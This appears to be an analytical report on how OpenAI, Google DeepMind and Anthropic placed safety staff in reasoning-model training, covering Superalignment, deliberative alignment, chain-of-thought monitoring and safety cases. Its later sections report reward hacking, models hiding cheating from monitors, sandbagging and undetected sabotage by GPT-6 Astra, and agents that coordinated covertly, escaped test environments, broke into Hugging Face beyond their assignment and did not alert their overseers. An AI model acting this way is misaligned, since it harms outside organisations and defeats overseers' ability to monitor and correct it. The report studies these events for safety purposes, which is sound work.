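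Staff changes could also provide evidence. If the mix of RL tasks stayed the same after Tworek left in January 2026, that would suggest no single leader's taste decided it, although Pachocki and other colleagues with similar histories remained. Comparing people like Brown with people who had done programming contests but never worked on games would help separate the overlapping backgrounds, but it would need many more people than these projects involved.

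The influence of games is most plausible in multi-agent training. Brown was on OpenAI's multi-agent team by mid-2025. If OpenAI began training models in groups well before Anthropic and Google did, even though all three had similar models and commercial reasons to do so, his arrival would be a likely cause. If all three began within a few months of one another, the better explanation would be that models had become good enough for group training to work.

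## Where safety staff stood in reasoning-model training

Safety staff may advise the people in charge, test a finished model before release, help design its training, or have the power to stop a training run. A company can employ many safety researchers who only advise and test. If a background in games led research leaders to give safety staff a smaller role, that role should have been smaller at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, whose founders came largely from language-model and safety research.

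### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its best-known safety team, Superalignment, in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as the team's leaders. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person and have it work on alignment, an idea that Jakub Pachocki still relied on in 2026.

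Both men had worked on reasoning. Sutskever had done early research on it, and the two had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step* with John Schulman and others. The paper's argument for rewarding each step of a solution was partly about safety, since a model trained this way learns to follow reasoning that people have approved.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. This was less definite than it sounded, because OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to the team and expected many other teams to contribute. The amount was also fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more chips.

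About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute. It had to draw on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said the team never learned whether the promise meant 5% a year for four years or almost all of it in the last year. These sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team, but Leike made the same complaint publicly.

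On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. Leike resigned within hours. A few days later he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its members to other research groups and gave Schulman responsibility for alignment research.

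Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer joint reply, he and Greg Brockman defended OpenAI's record of releasing models safely and said that future models would need rigorous testing, better security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They did not say how much of the promised compute the team had received.

When a head of Superalignment left, a former leader of the Dota 2 project took over from him the same day. But Leike blamed products rather than RL or reasoning research, and the reasoning project was expensive and had not yet led to a product.

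Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research. As a departing co-founder, he had reasons to be polite, but his account is hard to reconcile with Leike's unless support for alignment research had improved since May or the two men wanted different amounts of it.

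### Safety research in o1

OpenAI released o1-preview four months after it disbanded its Superalignment team. On OpenAI's credits page, half of the model's safety leads are also credited for research, as are four of the 14 people listed under safety research and three of the 17 who tested for dangerous capabilities. This suggests that some safety researchers helped to train the model, while most of the testers worked separately.

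The best evidence of what the safety researchers contributed is *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024), which describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models to follow safety rules. In RLHF, a model has to infer the rules from many examples of good and bad answers. Here it learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before answering. The training works as follows:

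1. The researchers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant rules, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the best.
4. They remove the rules from the prompts and train the first model to produce the same chains and answers, so it has to remember the rules.
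5. In a final stage of RL, the second model scores new answers against the rules. It does not see the chain of thought.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls that the rules forbid help with wrongdoing, and refuses.

OpenAI had already given some results in its announcement of o1. On difficult prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), o1-preview answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. A model that refuses more harmful requests usually also refuses more harmless ones, but o1-preview answered 97.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o.

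GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety training. Guan and colleagues tested that effect separately and found that models given only the imitation stage or only the RL stage did better than a model with no safety training but worse than one given both. Safety training in plain English also carried over to requests in other languages and in code. The tests mostly measured whether a model refused a request, which is different from how it behaves when working alone for hours with access to a computer.

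"Deliberative Alignment" has 15 authors, nine of whom are in the research tiers of o1's contributor list. Three of the nine (Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung) are listed as foundational contributors. Safety staff and reasoning researchers therefore designed this part of the training together. In the RL stage, a learned judge scored the responses, as in preference training, because no program can check whether a refusal was appropriate.

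### The rule on chains of thought

OpenAI also decided, for safety reasons, not to reward or penalise the content of o1's chain of thought during training. Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll make the test pass anyway." Penalising such sentences would make them rarer, but the model might either stop cheating or keep cheating without writing about it. Both changes would avoid the penalty, and the second would remove the evidence of cheating.

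OpenAI said when it announced o1 that reading a model's chain of thought might one day show whether the model was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The commercial benefits of restricting training were less obvious than those of hiding the text, which makes OpenAI's safety explanation for the restriction more credible.

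Pachocki was the rule's most prominent advocate. In July 2025 he wrote on X that the prospect of reading chains of thought had significantly influenced the design of OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. He argued that hiding the chain from users helped protect it, because the company would be under pressure to make a visible chain polite, and training it to be polite would make the model's intentions harder to learn. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a paper he had co-written that March with Bowen Baker and others, recommended against strong training pressure on the chain.

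Two of that paper's other authors were David Farhi, who had worked on OpenAI Five, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robot-hand team. Baker was first author of OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek paper, in which simulated players learned by self-play to use boxes and ramps. So people with experience in games and robotics helped argue for the most important safety rule in reasoning training. They may have been especially aware of the problem, since anyone who has trained a game-playing agent has probably seen it exploit a badly chosen reward.

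The rule also reversed part of the alignment team's earlier thinking. In 2023 Leike, Schulman and their co-authors saw a safety benefit in supervising each step of a model's reasoning, but by late 2024 OpenAI saw a safety benefit in leaving those steps unsupervised. In practice the rule applied mainly to RL. Deliberative alignment was a partial exception, because its imitation stage trained the model on chains of thought chosen for how well they used the safety rules.

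By September 2026 Pachocki was warning that monitoring the chain of thought was becoming less effective. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were listed first and second on a 2025 paper, signed by researchers from several labs, that called on developers to keep chains of thought readable.

According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the three then published a letter to the company's board and safety committees, asking OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with them that the industry needs a shared commitment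 on monitoring. The public statements don't settle why the three lost their jobs, but they show that both sides thought monitoring mattered.

### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

In late 2023 OpenAI had three safety groups, according to The Edge Singapore. Superalignment dealt with future systems, "safety systems" with current products, and "preparedness" with dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. The leadership of the last two has also changed repeatedly:

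| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry moves from head of preparedness to work on reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces him |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, the company's safety lead, leaves |
| April 2025 | Candela's departure from preparedness becomes public, and several teams now share its work |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic as head of preparedness |
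| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, announces that he is leaving, and Saachi Jain becomes interim head |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, who led safety reports for 12 launches, publishes an essay explaining why he quit |

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported most of the earlier changes and presented them as a collapse of safety leadership. Some of the moves could also have brought safety expertise closer to the models. Madry went from preparedness to reasoning research, where he co-wrote the paper on chains of thought with Baker and Pachocki. Tejal Patwardhan, who took over the daily management of preparedness in 2024, was a safety lead for o1 and contributed to its research. Some safety staff at OpenAI were also deep RL researchers, such as Weng, who had worked on the robot hand before she led safety.

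The head of preparedness was important enough for OpenAI to advertise a salary of $550,000 plus shares, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, but the job had already changed hands twice in two years. This turnover must have made it harder for any safety leader to build up authority.

The 2025 reorganisation put safety decisions under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence on a model's risks. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the two InstructGPT authors listed on the o1 page, chaired the group. It advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. Above those leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had the authority since September 2024 to delay a release.

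In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) links the change to a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams.

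Both descriptions may be accurate. Safety staff who report to a research executive can influence a model before it is finished, but they depend more on someone who also has research deadlines. Glaese's background doesn't suggest hostility to safety. She had been first author of DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences and a set of rules, and co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper. Jain, the interim head of safety systems, was one of the o1 safety leads who also had a research credit.

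Employees with access to the training process did not always have influence over it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that new models were not being monitored properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the company could release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The Times saw the messages. OpenAI said it takes all such reports seriously.

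Employees told the newspaper that Brockman, who had worked on OpenAI Five, and the chief information security officer made many of the company's daily security decisions. The report doesn't say whether Brockman answered the two employees. The executives gave a release date as their reason. Robinson made a similar complaint in his essay. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", and he blamed OpenAI's habit of hurrying from one launch to the next.

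### Safety cases for training runs

Until 2026 most of OpenAI's published safety rules applied to releasing a model. In 2023, for example, it introduced risk ratings and said it would release only models rated "low" or "medium". As late as May 2026, the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models that the company had released and, in some cases, models it used internally.

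After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave staff more power to interrupt training. Under rules it described in August, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, Help Net Security reported. The monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

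On 28 September OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, each document would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI companies explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet write a safety case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

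卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the fullest outline of how the process would work:

1. The training team explains how it will prevent the model from learning bad behaviour, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. A research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each can veto the run.
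4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the runs it affects.

Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the technical part includes measures to prevent training on the chain of thought. A training team would therefore have to demonstrate that it had followed the principle announced with o1. The leaders of a run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The board's safety committee and auditors would have access to the documents.

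The proposal would give the head of safety a formal veto over a training run. If the posts stayed as they were in September, Jain would hold that veto, and Pachocki would hold one as chief scientist. But Jain's teams reported to Glaese, who could also be a reviewer as a research vice president. Under the proposal, nobody could overrule Jain's veto, but she might find it difficult to use against her own superior. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, suggested that members of the board and technical staff should also have vetoes, so that the power didn't rest with one level of management.

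OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced and said a model needed a safety review to move from one stage to the next. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board committee may oversee them, which is weaker than a requirement. There is no publicly known case of a head of safety vetoing a run.

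There is better evidence that safety staff affected a release. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. The company kept the underlying model, which it hoped to use for further RL.

In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to have six people work inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training had rewarded models for undermining their safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four good choices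 but pointed out that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The assessors can advise and test, but nothing published gives them power over a training run.

By December, Altman and Brockman were calling for shared rules requiring every lab to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its systems passed agreed limits. They left open where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

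### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has had an AGI safety team for years, and its leaders include people from deep RL. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with Leike on learning from human preferences in 2017 and later led the company's AGI Safety Council. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, took charge of long-term alignment research and the safety of current Gemini models. Her work on Gemini suggests that safety staff helped shape its training. But Google has published much less about how Deep Think learned to reason, so it isn't clear whether safety staff helped design its RL.

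Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines levels of dangerous capability and sets out what should happen when a model approaches one. A plan then goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for review and approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). A September 2025 revision called for a safety case before the release of any model that reached certain levels, and before some large internal uses. Google therefore adopted safety cases a year before OpenAI's proposal, but for using models rather than for continuing to train them.

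Critics have focused on how Google reports its safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Because the report came late, outsiders couldn't check the tests when people started using the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time.

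### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its safety measures were insufficient, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Safety researchers have helped design Anthropic's training from the start. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then used an AI judge in reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment later used written rules and an AI judge in a similar way. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue his alignment research.

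Anthropic made a choice like OpenAI's with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and did not apply its usual character training to the model's thoughts. Anthropic has published so little about its reasoning RL that it is hard to say what else safety staff contributed.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made the clearest early promise to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the company had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set conditions for halting development in their first policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A later version of Anthropic's policy required something close to a safety case for models able to automate much of its research. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no financial stake in Anthropic, had a role in the most serious cases.

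In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Under the revised policy it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. It reasoned that one careful lab would achieve little by stopping while others went on.

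| Role of safety staff | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council and other committees | Internal reviewers, with the board and trust in serious cases |
| Testing before release | Yes; OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, with criticism of late reports | Yes |
| Designing the training | Deliberative alignment and the rule on chains of thought | Safety of Gemini models; part in Deep Think's RL unknown | Constitutional AI; part in reasoning RL mostly unpublished |
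| Power to stop a run | Shared power to pause after alerts from August 2026; veto proposed in September | Conditions for halting in its framework; no veto for safety staff known | Company promise to pause until February 2026; no veto for safety staff known |

Leaders' backgrounds explain little of this pattern. Anthropic, which safety researchers founded, weakened its promise to stop. Seven months later OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki, had led the Dota 2 project, proposed a veto for its head of safety. Anthropic may still have given its safety staff more influence in daily work, which published policies don't capture. Competition is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's decision. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the leading companies are in a race and that each will find it hard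 to be careful with a competitor close behind. OpenAI's new rules came after its agents attacked another company, and Pachocki had been chief scientist for more than two years by then.

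## How the resulting models behaved in training and testing

If leaders from games research had paid less attention to safety, their models might behave worse than those of other labs. Researchers have measured some of the models' behaviour in controlled experiments, mostly by reading what reasoning models write while they work. In 2026 some models also broke into real companies' computers during tests. Those incidents are more alarming than the experimental results but harder to compare between labs.

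### Cheating in the chain of thought

In March 2025, Bowen Baker, Jakub Pachocki and others at OpenAI advised against training pressure on the chain of thought, based on an experiment. The team used RL to train a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to pass without doing the work, for example by making the program quit before all the tests had run. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored each attempt for cheating.

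The monitor caught 95% of the most common kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then lowered the reward for attempts whose reasoning looked like cheating to the monitor. The model cheated less at first. With more training, it still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped writing about it, and the monitor could no longer detect much of the cheating.

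A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, which would make a good test result weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published the study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During an experimental RL run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate could have been higher at both points, because the figure counts only awareness that the model put into words.

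### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's more detailed safety document calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". A year earlier, Pachocki had co-written a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

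OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model can do those without writing much down.

Astra scored better than Sol on tests of behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also set traps, called honeypots, in which a model faced a very hard security task and could attack surrounding systems instead of solving it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol without its usual safeguards tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post gives 48% and 0% for a similar test.

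A model that leaves a honeypot alone may be staying within the limits of its task, or it may have detected the trap. Researchers would normally read its chain of thought to find out which, but Astra's has become less reliable. The drop from about half to zero is still encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself.

Pachocki gives three reasons why monitoring has become less effective. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down, which he attributes to better pre-training.

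The network's design may also matter. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation before each token is written. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further and ending up with models whose reasoning nobody could read. Neither this design nor better pre-training came from game-playing research.

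### Why rewarding outcomes can produce cheating

The best-known early example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). People understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The RL agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players.

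AlphaZero did not have this problem, because its developers wanted it to win and the rules of Go define winning exactly. A test on a piece of code is a much looser definition of good work. Suppose a reasoning model makes 16 attempts at a bug it can't fix. Fifteen fail and get a reward of 0, while one disables the failing test and gets 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so under DeepSeek's GRPO formula the cheat has an advantage of

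(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87.

That is more than twice the advantage a correct answer gets when a quarter of the group is correct. The formula does not distinguish cheating from solving the task. Because it gives a larger advantage to rare successes, a task that is too hard for the model, with a check the model can fool, is close to ideal for teaching it to cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in the company's own training that had to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The post also uses the boat from 2016 to illustrate an old problem.

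Developers can fix a check once they know how a model cheats on it, and OpenAI says it has invested heavily in such fixes. But more capable models find more complicated ways to cheat, so developers have to keep finding and closing new loopholes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test but had not given the agents internet access or permission to communicate with one another.

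The company's account begins two months earlier:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** An agent reaches the internet without permission.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by agents puts the store out of action. The security team's repairs also wipe the agents' message board, and testing resumes.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
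- **10–13 July:** Agents find login details for Hugging Face, break into its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.
- **13–19 July:** Agents gain full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI's investigators to the agents, and they make the connection with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

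OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days on the company's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

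Within four hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out a cheat for the whole test. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and believed that its scorer would reject answers clearly obtained by cheating, so they spent the following days trying to make their answers look legitimate. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn more about the scorer, and most were not after anything Hugging Face owned. OpenAI later explained that its own version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

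Greenblatt and his colleagues also looked for deception, and found that in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent had made one command look like another. In every case they saw, the agent was obviously testing the technique. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

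The agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

By agreement, the outside investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Almost all of its data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment, but they didn't check OpenAI's own report, so the account of events before and after that week comes from the company alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. One OpenAI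 team had noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant.

### What caused the break-in

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its evidence points to RL, because attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour, and it has not published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

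The difficulty of the test probably mattered too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task. They would have had less reason to look elsewhere for a solution if they could have reported failure without losing anything.

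OpenAI also traces the unauthorised messages to its training of agents to work in groups. In rare cases during training, agents without messaging tools found their own ways to collaborate, and this became more common as one run went on. OpenAI believes they were generalising from tasks where they had been allowed to communicate. Once they could communicate, agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it thought an action on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

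Noam Brown blames misaligned values, not the multi-agent design. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the transcripts partly support it. Communication let hundreds of agents pool their work, but it didn't require them to attack anyone. Agents with better values could have used the board to agree that the tasks were impossible, or to warn OpenAI. Still, better values and less communication could each have prevented much of the damage, so Brown's view is compatible with OpenAI's finding about group training.

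Training had taught the agents some limits. Pachocki points out that they did not try to manipulate people into helping them, though they broke other rules OpenAI had tried to teach them. He sees this as a failure of generalisation, meaning that the agents did not apply values from one kind of situation to another. He also says that if developers train models hard enough on difficult goals, even models that start out with good values may learn to find excuses for whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another developer's model, which he doesn't name.

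### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI came forward, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

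These disclosures bear on whether a games background is the main cause of such incidents. If it were, Anthropic should have been largely free of them. Amodei and Clark were among its founders, and probably few companies understood reward hacking better or had less of a tradition of building champion game players.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI had paused internal access to one model before the model's part in the break-in became public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to act in unwanted ways. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

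Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

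OpenAI separately delayed work on Astra. It had decided by 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it held back work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI restarted the largest planned RL run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

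In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks and tools that a model trains on, so the pause affected only part of Anthropic's training.

OpenAI had another incident in September, despite its new precautions, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models. The same month, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results.

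During its pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and discovered ways to communicate between environments the company had meant to isolate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments it built in response. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September.

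The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

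OpenAI did pause, and it says the pauses were expensive. But most of them followed an incident, and the two with a published length lasted two weeks and 11 days. They are stronger evidence that the company would stop after something went wrong than that it would stop beforehand.

### Pachocki's call to slow down

Pachocki wanted more than his company's temporary pauses. He warned in September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

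He thinks the best argument against slowing down is that other people will build dangerous AI systems, and that defending computers against them or developing protection against engineered diseases may take very capable models. He accepts this as a reason to build defensive systems but not as an excuse for recklessness.

In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's head of research called for an industry slowdown on the day the company published figures on how much its agents were working. He made the call even though OpenAI was automating its own research, which the research head thinks a lab must do to keep up. He promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he mainly argues for limits that apply to everyone, which would hurt OpenAI less than stopping alone.

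### Comparing the labs' records

Pachocki, who helped lead the Dota 2 project, has made one of the strongest public arguments for slowing down. His essay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a background in games makes research leaders careless about safety. But it reflects his views in 2026, after several serious incidents caused by models that were trained while he was in charge of research, so it doesn't show that he was cautious enough earlier.

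The incidents don't show which lab was more careful. OpenAI's incident involved about 1,200 agents over a week and was caused partly by training agents to communicate. Anthropic attributed its own to misconfigured tests. A lab that runs more security tests has more chances of an accident, and neither company has published how many tests it ran, so their accident rates can't be calculated.

Labs also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI gave outside investigators its agents' raw chains of thought, which Greenblatt called an excellent precedent. A lab that examines its records closely and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that doesn't examine them.
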